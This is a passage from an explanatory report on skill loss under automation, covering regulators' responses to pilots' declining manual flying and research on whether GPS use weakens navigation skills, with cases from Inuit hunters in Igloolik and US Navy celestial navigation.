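- preventing and recovering from an upset
- recovering from a full stall
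- flying with unreliable airspeed

In training for unreliable airspeed, pilots learn to ignore the false readings and fly by the aircraft's pitch and engine power. The Air France co-pilots needed this skill, as did the pilots in the NASA study, who flew before the rule took effect. Older US rules also require some hand flying in training, including a take-off and an instrument approach with a simulated engine failure. European rules require upset training too.

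But the FAA concedes in its 2022 guidance that many of the required exercises are familiar and repetitive, so they may not measure a pilot's underlying skill.

The compulsory exercises, such as occasional sessions on stalls, prepare pilots for rare emergencies but don't give them the regular hand flying that was associated with greater precision in the simulator studies. No US rule sets how often pilots must fly by hand on ordinary flights.

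### An audit, and an appeal to other countries

In January 2016 the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, reported on its oversight of manual flying. The FAA had warned three years earlier that pilots should fly by hand more, but he found that it was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots did so. It had also not made sure that airlines' training concentrated enough on manual skills. He recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots had enough opportunity to learn and practise those skills. In 2017 the FAA sent airlines a second safety alert, this time on proficiency in manual flying.

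The United States raised manual flying at ICAO's Assembly in 2019, in a working paper with Canada, Peru, and Trinidad and Tobago. They argued that relying on automation had improved safety but was probably reducing pilots' practice at flying by hand, and that pilots without enough of this experience might be unable or reluctant to take over when automation failed. ICAO had introduced provisions on upset training in 2014, but they left out many of the simulator manoeuvres that the FAA required. The four countries asked ICAO to examine training and airline policies in a representative sample of countries, and to decide whether its standards needed to change.

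The sponsors' most striking evidence came from an update to the 2013 working group's research. Errors in manual flying caused or contributed to 92% of accidents worldwide from 2009 to 2016 that involved control of the flight path. This is weaker evidence of skill decay than it seems, because pilots fly nearly all take-offs and most landings by hand, and that is when most accidents happen. Such errors would be common in these accidents even if every pilot were in practice. The sponsors gave no figure for how often pilots made similar errors on flights that ended safely, or for how many of the errors came from lack of practice. But they did report that the errors tended to occur alongside inadequate training.

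ICAO's panel on training and licensing produced an Automation Study Report in November 2023, which ICAO later published as Circular 361. *Supporting Enhancements in Pilot Competence* (2025), an ICAO working paper that the United States presented with the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that the panel found problems with how both training and airline operations treat manual and automated flight. It suggests that ICAO may therefore need to redefine some of the competencies it wants pilots assessed on. ICAO's current list has separate entries for controlling the flight path with automation and by hand, although pilots often combine the two.

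The 2025 paper was mainly an argument against adopting ICAO's competency-based training method too quickly. The pilots' federation has an interest in that argument, because supporters of the method suggest that it could reduce training hours. But the paper's sponsors also give a reason to doubt that new definitions would change much soon. Of the 67 countries that answered an ICAO survey in 2023, 52% had not implemented the method at all. ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission* (2025) records that the Assembly's technical commission supported a science-based approach and referred the paper to expert groups.

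### What the FAA now asks of airlines

Nine years after the working group recommended new guidance, the FAA published Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management*, in November 2022. The circular covers everything pilots do to keep an aircraft on the right path at the right speed, with one chapter on manual flying. The FAA describes hand flying as the foundation of a pilot's other technical skills and notes that pilots usually do it for only a small part of each flight, around take-off and landing.

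The circular recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on passenger flights, at least occasionally for an entire departure or arrival, and potentially for a whole flight. Pilots should practise with different combinations of aids, such as steering by hand with the flight director on, or flying with the flight director, autopilot and autothrottle all off. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue and the crew's experience. Airlines should avoid blanket rules, such as banning hand flying at night.

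Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, which leaves three or four people to share one take-off and one landing. The FAA wants airlines to give these pilots regular time at the controls. It also asks airlines to plan how pilots will regain proficiency after an absence, which became a practical problem after the pandemic.

The FAA recommends including surprises in pilot training, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. The FAA also reports a pattern in accidents and incidents in which pilots made manual errors during abnormal events because of weak cognitive skills, which agrees with the NASA study.

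The circular advises against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless an airline has validated scientific evidence for them. This fits the research, since nobody has established how much practice an airline pilot needs to maintain their skill.

But leaving the decision to each captain keeps the loop in the small model in place, while a fixed share of manual flying would break it. On every flight, pilots who feel rusty can decide not to fly manually, and each decision may be reasonable on its own.

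None of this has the force of law. The FAA still lists the circular as active and writes in it that pilots "must" be able to fly the aircraft by hand at any time, but the circular only describes one acceptable way of meeting existing training rules. An airline can propose another way or ignore the advice about everyday flights, but it cannot skip the manoeuvres that the training rules require.

### Europe's more cautious version

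In June 2025 EASA revised its bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, which still encourages airlines to include hand flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the FAA's circular raises the possibility of extensive manual flying in normal operations, but says airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots can practise. It lists factors much like the FAA's and adds altitude, advising against practice in the airspace with 1,000-foot separation. A European pilot following this advice would have to use a simulator to practise hand flying at the height where the Air France crew lost control.

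The bulletin is not mandatory either. EASA judged that the safety concern did not justify a safety directive, which would have compelled action. The 2025 version is also slightly weaker than the 2013 one, because it no longer asks airlines to agree the conditions for hand flying with their national authority. This saves some paperwork for an airline that wants to allow more hand flying, but it also gives the authority one less occasion to question an airline that allows none.

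In both versions, twelve years apart, EASA observes in almost the same words that airlines' policies range from using full automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible. EASA may have kept the old text without rechecking it, but it evidently saw no reason to report that the policies had converged.

| Measure | Whom it addresses | Does it bind them? |
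|---|---|---|
| US rule on stalls, upsets and hand-flown manoeuvres in simulators (2013, in force from 2019) | US airlines | Yes |
| ICAO provisions on upset training (2014) | Member states | Partly; a state may depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO |
| FAA safety alerts (2013, 2017) | US airlines | No |
| Advisory circular from the FAA (2022) | US airlines and training centres | No |
| Bulletin from EASA (2013, revised 2025) | European airlines and national authorities | No |

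### Why airlines restrict hand flying

Airlines have a good reason to keep the autopilot on. EASA credits automation with substantially improving safety, because it flies routine procedures more precisely and frees the crew to monitor the flight. The altitude errors in the NASA study also support using it. Permitting more hand flying means accepting a few more small errors on passenger flights in return for better skills in an emergency that most of the airline's pilots will never face. In crowded airspace, an altitude error can also bring an aircraft too close to another, and some procedures require the autopilot for precision.

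Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of 23 airlines (22 in the article's summary) by the consultancy International Development of Technology. Its president, Sunjoo Advani, presented the results at a training conference in a talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Respondents described a strong fear of flight data monitoring, in which an airline's software checks recordings of every flight and flags those that go outside set limits. Pilots left the automation on because they did not want to show up in the data as "the bad guys". EASA recommends that airlines use the same monitoring to weigh the benefits of manual flying against its drawbacks. Whether monitoring encourages or discourages manual flying probably depends on what happens to pilots whose flights are flagged.

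Some airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying in normal service. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* reports a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, in which only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions. In the same survey, 92% wanted training to put more emphasis on sudden changes between automatic and manual flight. The 36% understates how many pilots could practise, because policies with restrictions still allow some manual flying, and the FAA itself wants captains to consider weather and workload when deciding whether to fly manually.

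The 2025 survey reached heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. Seven of the 23 airlines (about 30%) admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots flew by hand, and four (about 17%) trained for manual flying only in simulators. All the European airlines trained for it both in simulators and on ordinary flights. They also all said that they knew their pilots' proficiency, though Advani doubted some of those answers. Most respondents favoured practice on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about whether any of it should be compulsory.

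One respondent said that less experienced pilots tended to practise manual flying less than experienced ones, and asked how they were going to gain the experience. The comment suggests that low skill leads to more use of automation, a link the simulator studies left open. It is only one comment, and junior pilots may fly by hand less because a captain or a company rule stops them. But voluntary practice would be expected to produce this pattern, and an airline could easily check for it in data it already records.

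This survey could not establish the skills crisis claimed in Halldale's headline, because it asked managers about policies and did not test pilots. Advani's other evidence is closer to a test of pilots' skills. At one airline outside Europe, 25 to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on the approach, where an airliner normally needs little, though their landings were not necessarily bad. He also described a senior instructor who struggled to fly straight and level in direct law, a backup mode in which the flight computers give the pilot much less help. Pilots rarely fly in that mode, so the instructor may never have been good at it.

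### Did it work?

Regulators succeeded in changing what pilots practise in simulators, but they can point to much less progress in everyday flying. The 2019 survey of pilots and the 2025 survey of managers used different questions, so comparing them does not show a trend, and neither measured how precisely pilots now fly. Repeating the NASA study with pilots trained under the 2019 requirements would be a fair test of that training, at least for unreliable airspeed.

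Experts gave similar warnings in 1996, 2013, 2019, 2022 and 2023. The repetition could mean that the regulators' response failed. It could also mean that the response is working but has to be permanent, because automation reduces practice every day and each new group of pilots needs the same reminder.

The warnings were also not fully independent of one another. EASA cited the FAA's alert in 2013 and the FAA's circular in 2025, the FAA based its circular partly on the working group's report, and the United States drew on the same group's research when it lobbied ICAO. Abbott, who worked on the 2025 survey presentation, had helped lead both the 1996 team and the 2013 group. The warnings' emphasis also shifted over time from understanding the automation towards flying without it. The five warnings are therefore weaker evidence of a persistent decline than five separate measurements would be.

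Meanwhile, airline safety improved. After the Colgan crash, US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years without an accident that killed more than one passenger, until a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that fading skills were making flying more dangerous overall, but it does not show that pilots kept their skills. Better automation prevents many of the situations in which pilots would need those skills, so the accident rate can fall while pilots become less able to cope when the automation fails.

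Weak manual flying skills can still lead to fatal crashes. In February 2019 the crew of an Atlas Air Boeing 767 cargo flight accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing as they approached Houston. The first officer became disoriented and put the plane into a steep dive, and all three people aboard died. Practice in basic instrument flying might have helped him, although the safety board also found that he had a history of training failures unknown to the airline.

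Crashes are now too rare to show whether the 2019 training requirements worked. Suppose, using an invented rate, that without the requirements US passenger airlines would have one fatal crash from poor manual handling every ten years on average. Even if the new training did nothing, there would be about a 50% chance of seven years without such a crash (e<sup>−0.7</sup> ≈ 0.50). It would take about thirty years without one to bring that chance down to 5%. Airlines could learn much sooner by using their own flight recordings to compare, year by year, how precisely pilots fly after the autopilot disconnects.

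On this evidence, regulators have partly countered pilots' dependence on autopilots. The law requires a minimum of emergency training, but how much pilots fly by hand from week to week still depends on airlines' policies and pilots' confidence.

### Fewer pilots in the cockpit

AVweb's *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder* reports that in the week the FAA issued its circular promoting manual flying skills, EASA asked ICAO to start work on a framework for flying large airliners with smaller crews ("optimised crew/single-pilot operations"). EASA said such flights would have to be at least as safe as current ones.

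The two main proposals would reduce the number of pilots on a flight. In extended minimum-crew operations, a long-haul flight would carry two pilots, and one would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole way. Airlines would save on salaries, which are a large cost on long routes that now need three or four pilots.

The second pilot is part of the fallback if the autopilot fails. The second pilot also checks the flying pilot's actions, takes over if the other falls ill, and handles the radio and checklists while the other flies by hand. Under FAA guidance, the pilot who is not flying should always be ready and able to intervene. A lone pilot taking over from a failed autopilot would have to fly, diagnose the fault and talk to air traffic control at the same time. Bainbridge thought an operator needed a lighter workload than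 usual at such a moment. A second pilot does not always prevent a crash. The Air France aircraft had two pilots at the controls, and the captain returned to the cockpit before it hit the water.

Smaller crews might improve manual practice on long-haul routes, because two pilots would share the landings instead of three or four, and each would land more often. The larger loss would come with single-pilot flights, because most captains learn the job as first officers, beside someone more experienced. Without first officers, airlines would need another way to train captains.

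A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre studied both ideas for EASA, and the study ended on 18 June 2025, according to the pilots' federation's statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The researchers could not show that flying with one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as flying with two. Their concerns included fatigue, the sudden illness of the pilot on duty, and the loss of cross-checking. The federation welcomed the result as validating its concerns but accepted that it was not final.

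The title of AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* overstates the decision. EASA said it had no timeline for changing the rules and that single-pilot flights were not foreseeable within the next decade. Airbus answered that "for the foreseeable future" a well-rested and competent pilot would remain in command, with appropriate automation, which leaves open how many pilots there should be. If airlines eventually cut crews to one pilot, changing back would be slow because they would have to recruit and train thousands of first officers, and they might have fewer captains able to teach them.

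## Satellite navigation and the wayfinding of everyday users

The 747 pilots who lost track of their route without the flight management computer worked for airlines that were supposed to keep them in practice. Nobody has that responsibility for people who follow a phone through a city. If dependence on satellite navigation reinforces itself, no rule or training programme interrupts the process, so everyday navigation is a good case for studying it. Dependence is hard to measure here, though, because researchers mostly have to ask people how much they use GPS.

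### A mental map or a chain of turns

People navigate without a device in two ways, which rely on different parts of the brain. One is to build a mental map of where landmarks are in relation to one another. This relies on the hippocampus, which also handles memories of events. The other is to learn a chain of turns, such as left at the church and then right at the petrol station. This relies on the caudate nucleus, a region involved in habits like riding a bicycle. A chain of turns takes little attention, so it suits a daily commute, but it doesn't help when the road past the church is closed, whereas a person with a mental map can work out a detour.

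*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) suggests that following turn-by-turn guidance, which resembles a chain of turns, may exercise the habit system at the expense of the mental map. But a guided driver does not have to remember the turns or the landmarks that mark them, because the phone announces each turn as it comes up. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools* cites a 2006 experiment in which users of a mobile guide remembered the intersections on their route less well than map users did, as one would expect if guidance exercised neither the habit system nor the mental map.

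### What people learn on a guided route

In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues had people walk six routes. One group used a GPS device, another used maps, and a third walked each route unaided after walking it once with an experimenter. At the end of each route, the walkers estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape. The GPS group did worse at both tasks than the group that had walked the route before. They also travelled further and stopped more often than the other two groups, though they were just as likely to reach the destination.

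Some of this may have been due to the device. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggested that participants were not used to GPS, that the small screen could not always show both the walker and the destination, and that a constantly updating display encourages people to look down. Most people are now used to GPS, and screens have grown.

Later experiments show more clearly that people can reach a place without learning their way around it. Münzer and colleagues (2012) found that people with turn-by-turn guidance made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but learned the layout less well. In a driving simulator, Fenech and colleagues (2010) found that people given spoken directions were worse at recognising scenes along the route and slower when they tried to drive it again. In the experiment in *Relationships between Methods for Presenting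 Information on Navigation Tools*, users of a tool that displayed the route simply followed it and remembered the scenery less well than users of a paper map with no route marked.

The results are mixed, however. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed six experiments that tested people's knowledge of a place after they had travelled through it with or without GPS. The GPS group did worse in two, about the same in two and better in two. The two better results are weak evidence that GPS helps, because in one experiment the participants could still use the device during the test, and in the other they drew more paths on their maps but no more landmarks.

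These experiments measure what people know about one place after a short visit, not how well they can navigate unaided. A passenger who sleeps through a journey can't draw the route afterwards either, but her sense of direction hasn't worsened. To find out whether GPS weakens the skill itself, researchers have to take the device away and test people somewhere new.

### Fifty drivers in Montreal

Dahmani and Bohbot studied 50 healthy adults aged 19 to 35 who drove at least four days a week in Montreal. Interviewers asked them how much they had used GPS at different times in their lives and estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use. The participants also filled in two questionnaires, one on how often they relied on GPS in various situations and one on how dependent on it they felt.

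They then explored two virtual mazes without any aid. In the first, twelve paths led out from a central platform into a landscape with mountains, trees and pyramids. The participants saw the paths in neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair hid an object. When the researchers then paired the paths differently, somebody who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would often go wrong, while somebody who had learned that the object lay slightly to the right of the pyramids would still find it. Each person did this test twice, with four choices each time.

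The second maze had eight paths, four of them blocked. Participants collected objects from the open paths, and once the barriers were gone, they had to find the remaining objects without repeating a path. After learning the task, they repeated it with a wall hiding the landscape, which makes it harder for people who rely on landmarks. Finally, they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it, and raters scored how much each had used a mental map.

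The table gives the correlations with hours of GPS use. A dagger marks those that Dahmani and Bohbot counted as significant. The last column covers a follow-up about three years later.

| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours and score (50 drivers) | GPS hours since first test and change in score (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve paths: rounds needed to learn | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Twelve paths: first test with new pairs | −0.22 † | 0.05 |
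| Twelve paths: second test with new pairs | −0.08 | −0.68 † |
| Twelve paths: both tests together | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Eight paths: rounds needed to learn | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Eight paths: errors while learning | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| Eight paths: errors with landmarks hidden | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Eight paths: map drawing | −0.22 † | −0.52 † |
| Eight paths: use of a mental map | −0.20 † | −0.27 |
| Eight paths: landmarks used | −0.21 † | −0.32 † |
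| Eight paths: landmarks noticed | −0.26 † | −0.57 |

People who had used GPS more drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks, but they learned both mazes as quickly as people who had used it less. Total hours of driving were not significantly linked to any of the scores, so driving time alone does not explain the pattern.

The correlations in the middle column are small. A correlation of −0.22 means that GPS hours account for about 5% of the variation in scores. Dahmani and Bohbot also used one-sided intervals, similar to the one-sided test in Ebbatson's study of pilots. In an ordinary two-sided test with 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, and none of the five does. Dahmani and Bohbot calculated each interval separately, which does not correct for testing many measures at once, although they argue that their resampling method does.

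On the other hand, across the two questionnaires and the follow-up, 16 of the 55 correlations in the study's main table are significant, all in the predicted direction, while chance alone would give about three. The 55 are not independent, since they come from the same people and overlapping measures, but a real though modest association is the more likely explanation.

Dahmani and Bohbot also asked whether heavy GPS users are worse at using a mental map or just less inclined to use one. They looked separately at the 17 people who had relied on a mental map in the eight-path maze. In this group, heavier GPS users noticed fewer landmarks, but no other link was significant. Seventeen people are too few to settle the question. The answer matters because an unused habit should be easier to bring back than a lost ability.

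### Thirteen people, three years later

Dahmani and Bohbot invited all 50 participants back after about three years. They had not planned the follow-up, many participants had moved away or could not be reached, and 13 came. Those who had used GPS more since then declined more steeply on the second test with new pairs, in map drawing and in the number of landmarks they used. The other eight measures showed no significant link to GPS use.

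With 13 people, one or two unusual participants can create or hide a correlation. A correlation of −0.32 counted as significant, but one of −0.57, whose interval ran from −0.95 to 0.61, did not. In the second test with new pairs, which gave the strongest result, each person made only four choices, so one different answer changes a person's score by a quarter of the scale. A negative correlation could also arise without heavy users getting worse, if light users improved on their second visit to the mazes and heavy users did not.

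The obvious objection is that people with poor spatial memory choose to use GPS, rather than GPS use harming their memory. Dahmani and Bohbot's answer depends on a questionnaire in which participants rated their own sense of direction. If poor navigators were compensating, heavy users should have rated themselves lower, but the ratings were almost uncorrelated with lifetime GPS hours (0.07) and reliance on GPS (−0.01). Heavier use over the three years was not significantly linked to a falling self-rating either. Only the feeling of dependence on GPS was linked to a poor self-rating (−0.58), and Dahmani and Bohbot adjusted for that.

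This answer works only if people's self-ratings reflect the ability the mazes measured, and in this sample they mostly did not. The ratings had no significant link with any score in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, people who thought they had a good sense of direction learned faster but did worse on the second test with new pairs. So people with weak spatial memory could rely on GPS without considering themselves poor navigators. In the follow-up, the correlation between GPS hours and the change in self-rating was 0.29, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.98, which is compatible with almost any relationship. A third factor could also be involved. For example, people who take little interest in their surroundings might both use GPS more and notice fewer landmarks.

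A sample of thirteen people is too small to establish that GPS use causes a decline in spatial memory. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions and ask for a larger replication, though they call the relationship "likely to be causal".

### Larger samples

Topete, He and colleagues (2024) used bigger samples in *How is GPS used?* and registered their plans before collecting data. They ran one study online with 188 people and another in person with 61, nearly all of student age. Across all 249, people who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction lower (a correlation of −0.56) and felt more anxious about finding their way (0.43).

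The people who came in person also learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus, pointed from each to the others and placed them on a blank map. Those who felt more dependent on GPS did worse (−0.34). The link between performance and how often they used turn-by-turn directions was weaker (−0.23) and not significant.

Feeling dependent on GPS is different from using it, because the feeling is partly a judgement of one's own ability. Someone who gets lost easily is right to say that she needs GPS, even if using it had not affected her sense of direction. One item on Dahmani and Bohbot's dependence scale asks people whether they get lost easily without GPS. A correlation between feeling dependent and navigating badly is therefore poor evidence that GPS harms people's navigation.

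A meta-analysis of 18 studies by Miola and colleagues found that more GPS use was associated with weaker knowledge of the environment (−0.18) and a poorer self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). The estimate for wayfinding performance was 0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41. Eight of the nine wayfinding experiments they reviewed measured performance while the GPS group was still using the device. This estimate therefore mostly reflects how well GPS works, and it is not good evidence that people find their way just as well after years of using it. The interval is also too wide to show whether GPS helped or hurt performance.

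They also judged 69% of the studies they reviewed to have a moderate or high risk of bias. None of the experiments reported keeping participants or researchers unaware of who was in which group, and nearly every study used its own navigation task.

These studies leave open whether people lose the skill or never acquire it. Most of the participants were young adults, so some may have had GPS since they began to drive. For *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults of all ages. They reported results consistent with the concern that relying on GPS hinders younger adults in developing navigation skills and makes them more anxious. This is thin evidence that people never acquire the skill, because it comes from a conference poster whose abstract gives no figures, and the participants rated their own skills. A one-time survey also cannot separate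 the effects of growing up with GPS from those of being young and having had less practice at finding the way.

The best recent evidence is more reassuring for people who learned to navigate before using GPS. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) studied 895 drivers with an average age of 71, of whom 82% used GPS. More frequent users rated their ability to orient themselves lower, but they did no worse on online tests of spatial orientation and memory. The researchers suggest that these drivers formed their spatial skills before GPS became common. If GPS caused serious skill decay, more frequent users should have scored worse, unless better navigators used it more.

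### Does use feed on itself?

A dependence ratchet requires that lower skill lead to more use. With GPS, confidence may matter more than skill. Among the older drivers, GPS use was linked to low confidence but not to measured ability, and Topete and colleagues found that anxious people used turn-by-turn directions more. A loop could therefore form without any loss of skill, in which a nervous driver follows the phone, never finds out that she would have managed without it, and stays nervous. Topete and colleagues mention that the loop might also involve a loss of ability, and Miola and colleagues think that causation does run in both directions. But none of these studies followed confidence, use and skill together over time in enough people to show such a loop.

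There is also evidence that familiarity with a place limits dependence on GPS. Topete and colleagues asked people how they would use GPS for places they had visited never, a few times or often. Reported use of every function fell as places became more familiar. They had expected people with a poor sense of direction to cut back less, but found no significant difference. The most common use was checking travel time and traffic, which even a perfect mental map could not provide. If people behave as they report, their dependence on GPS for any particular journey tends to wear off, and their overall dependence stabilises at the level their new journeys require.

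Familiarity with a route may not curb GPS use equally for everyone. Guidance seems to make people learn a place more slowly, so someone who follows every instruction may need more trips before the route feels familiar. Among the older GPS users, about 12% had guidance on for the whole of a familiar journey. They were more often men, tended to be younger than the other older drivers, and used more of the other technology in their cars. Their orientation scores were no worse than those of people who never used GPS, so they may keep it on because they like the technology or want to hear about traffic.

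People also use GPS in ways that could help them learn. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, found that people who used it to orient themselves reported more dependence but scored higher on a map task. This doesn't fit well with the simple version of the loop, in which more dependence means less skill. It fits better with the idea that any harm comes from following instructions without looking around. Designers could test this idea by adding landmarks to the directions. Morrissey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which such directions helped people learn more about their surroundings.

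Only an experiment can settle whether relying on GPS weakens people's navigation skills or weak skills lead people to rely on GPS. Researchers would randomly assign some drivers to use guidance on every trip for a year and others to do without it, and test both groups unaided before and after. They would then lift the restrictions and see which drivers chose to use guidance. The closest study Miola and colleagues found was by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), whose participants used GPS in augmented-reality glasses for about three hours a week. After three months, the study found no significant effect on how well they judged directions or found their way. But three months is short, and Miola and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as high. More recent work has not run the needed experiment either. *Navigating by Design* (Liu, Zhang and Sun, 2025) randomly assigned 78 people to visual,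 spoken or combined guidance in a virtual car, but had no group without guidance.

### A loss worth accepting?

Jennifer Bernstein, a geographer at the University of Southern California, argues in *Yes, GPS apps make you worse at navigating* that the loss of navigational skill is real and that people should accept it. She treats GPS as a prosthesis that supplements a person's spatial awareness. People already do many things through technology, such as driving, and she suspects that critics of GPS are nostalgic for a simpler time that they have partly imagined. She also points out that GPS gives some people new abilities, letting sight-impaired people find their way alone and helping those who are anxious about getting lost.

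Among older drivers who scored poorly on an orientation test, GPS users drove about 6,400 miles a year and the others about 5,000. Morrissey and colleagues conclude that doctors and others who advise older people should recommend GPS to help them keep driving. The causation could run the other way, because people who drive more have more reason to use GPS. But even a modest gain in independence could matter more to a 75-year-old than a better mental map.

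Bernstein concedes to the critics that the least confident users are caught in a feedback cycle, although nobody has shown that the cycle exists. Her prosthesis argument allows for a large loss of skill, but it depends on the device continuing to work or on its failure having mild consequences. A driver whose phone dies in a city with road signs and people to ask usually just loses some time. The argument is much weaker for an Inuit hunter far from home or a ship's crew whose signal is being jammed, because they have to fall back on their unaided skill.

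## Keeping or losing a fallback for satellite navigation

Most fallbacks for satellite navigation depend on other people. A driver whose phone dies relies on road signs that somebody else put up, and one person can't keep a network of radio beacons running or replace every navigation teacher who retires. An institution or a community has to do it, and its members may have little reason to pay for something they hardly ever use.

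### Hunters in Igloolik

Igloolik is an Inuit settlement on a low island in the Canadian Arctic, where ice covers the sea for much of the year. Landmarks are few, and a magnetic compass works badly so close to the magnetic pole. *Old Routes, New Trails* (Aporta, 2003) describes how hunters there travel without maps or instruments. They name sixteen bearings in relation to four winds. The wind can shift without anyone noticing, so they check their direction against snowdrifts, especially *uqalurait*, which the prevailing wind shapes to point west-north-west. They also use place names, tides, currents, stars and the movements of animals.

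Boys learned these methods outside school by travelling with experienced relatives, who would ask them during a tea break or after a hunt where some distant place lay. Snowmobiles, unlike dog teams, are too fast and loud for teaching on the move. Families had also moved into permanent settlements from 1959, and their children spent much of their time at school and later in paid jobs, often hunting only on weekends. This way of teaching was therefore already in decline when the first GPS receivers arrived in the mid-1990s.

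The anthropologist Claudio Aporta began his fieldwork in 1998. About 40 hunters owned a GPS receiver then, and 20 to 30 were using one or learning to. Some had received theirs free with an all-terrain vehicle. Hunters had to understand geographic coordinates to use early models, and most found these too abstract. In May 2000 the US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal, and soon a receiver costing less than $500 could show a hunter's position accurately on a map.

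The receivers made some trips possible for the first time. Herve Paniaq, a respected elder, said that he would stop and wait in windless fog, but people with GPS could now keep going. Walrus hunters saved fuel by heading straight back to camp instead of aiming for the coast and correcting their course once they saw it. Experienced hunters mostly used GPS for the last step of a journey. In one blizzard, an elder led his party all the way to the lake where their cabin stood before asking for a GPS reading.

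George Qulaut, a hunter in his late forties, remembered coming home from a walrus hunt in thick fog. His brother-in-law's GPS pointed straight at Igloolik. His uncle Satuqsi, an elder, agreed about the direction but insisted on following the coast because he expected ice on the direct line. Qulaut thought that following the GPS would have left them stuck in the ice.

Aporta found it difficult to describe a definite pattern of GPS use because each hunter's circumstances differed, but he reported some general tendencies. Inuit who had grown up on the land and never gone to school generally did not use GPS, and knowledgeable hunters used it as a supplement. Younger hunters who knew less of the older methods relied on it most. This suggests that they had never fully learned those methods, rather than learned and then lost them. It also fits the idea that having less skill leads people to use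 GPS more, although young people may just have liked the technology more.

Several fatal and near-fatal incidents had alarmed the community, where people already worried that young hunters relied too heavily on snowmobiles and electronic aids. Aporta gives no count and does not trace any death to a GPS failure. Few hunters owned a GPS receiver when the worry began, and his main example of what could go wrong is a snowmobile breaking down. The incidents are better evidence that travelling without the old skills is dangerous than that GPS destroyed those skills.

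The local research centre responded with a course and a CD-ROM in Inuktitut, the Inuit language. Its staff hoped that young people's fascination with GPS would lead them to learn about travel and survival more broadly. Aporta reports signs that more people used their receivers and took an interest in Inuit wayfinding, but nobody formally evaluated the course. The centre also loaded maps onto receivers for free, and some high school teachers added GPS to survival lessons on their own initiative. These efforts were small compared with rebuilding the skill, which takes years of travelling with someone who already has it and would require that time from elders and families.

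The thesis chapter became the article *Satellite Culture* (Aporta and Higgs, 2005). It draws on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who thought that modern devices deliver a result while hiding the work and social ties that used to produce it. His example was a coffee machine, which makes coffee at the press of a button, without the skill of grinding beans by hand. Likewise, a GPS receiver gives travellers their position without requiring them to look at the snow. But in the thesis, Aporta left open whether GPS was weakening local knowledge or extending what hunters could do.

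The geographers Palmer and Rundstrom were among the published critics. According to a blog post, *The Meaning of Life cannot be found by Global Positioning Systems*, they replied that specialists in geographic information had been studying such questions for over a decade and that the article missed important nuances. The post's writer, who signs as ClaireM, objected that GPS had made her more confident about hiking in unfamiliar country. She attributed young people's reliance on GPS to the lack of programmes teaching Inuit navigation. Aporta's history partly supports her, because the old teaching had begun to break down before GPS arrived. He also calls Inuit methods "perfectly reliable", but the hunters he interviewed said that fog could stop even experienced people.

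However, a teaching programme would need teachers, and Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* reports that many of the residents who knew most about wayfinding were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land.

### The Navy and the stars

In celestial navigation, a sailor uses a sextant to measure the angle between a star and the horizon at an exactly known time. A star directly overhead is at 90 degrees, and each degree less means the ship is 60 nautical miles further from the spot on Earth directly beneath the star. The sailor looks up the position of that spot in an almanac. If the star is at 50 degrees, the ship is somewhere on a circle 2,400 nautical miles from the spot. A second star gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third star shows which of the two is the ship's position. An error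 of one sixtieth of a degree moves a circle by a nautical mile, so the method takes practice, especially on a rolling deck.

Accounts differ on when the US Naval Academy at Annapolis stopped teaching celestial navigation. Laursen (2015), in *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant*, gives 1998, while the U.S. Navy gives 2006. Both can be right, since KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* explains that some lessons continued for a few years after the main course ended. Of the Navy's other routes for training officers, the programme for students at civilian universities stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2000, and Officer Candidate School did not teach it.

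Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, a deputy head of department at the Naval Academy, told reporters that the Navy had stopped teaching celestial navigation "because computers are great", but that now "there's no backup". The Los Angeles Times (2015) attributed the subject's return to the growing threat of cyberattack, so the Navy was responding to a danger it foresaw rather than an accident it had suffered. Rogers slightly overstated the lack of a backup, because the Navy had resumed training ship navigators in the subject in 2011, according to Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation*.

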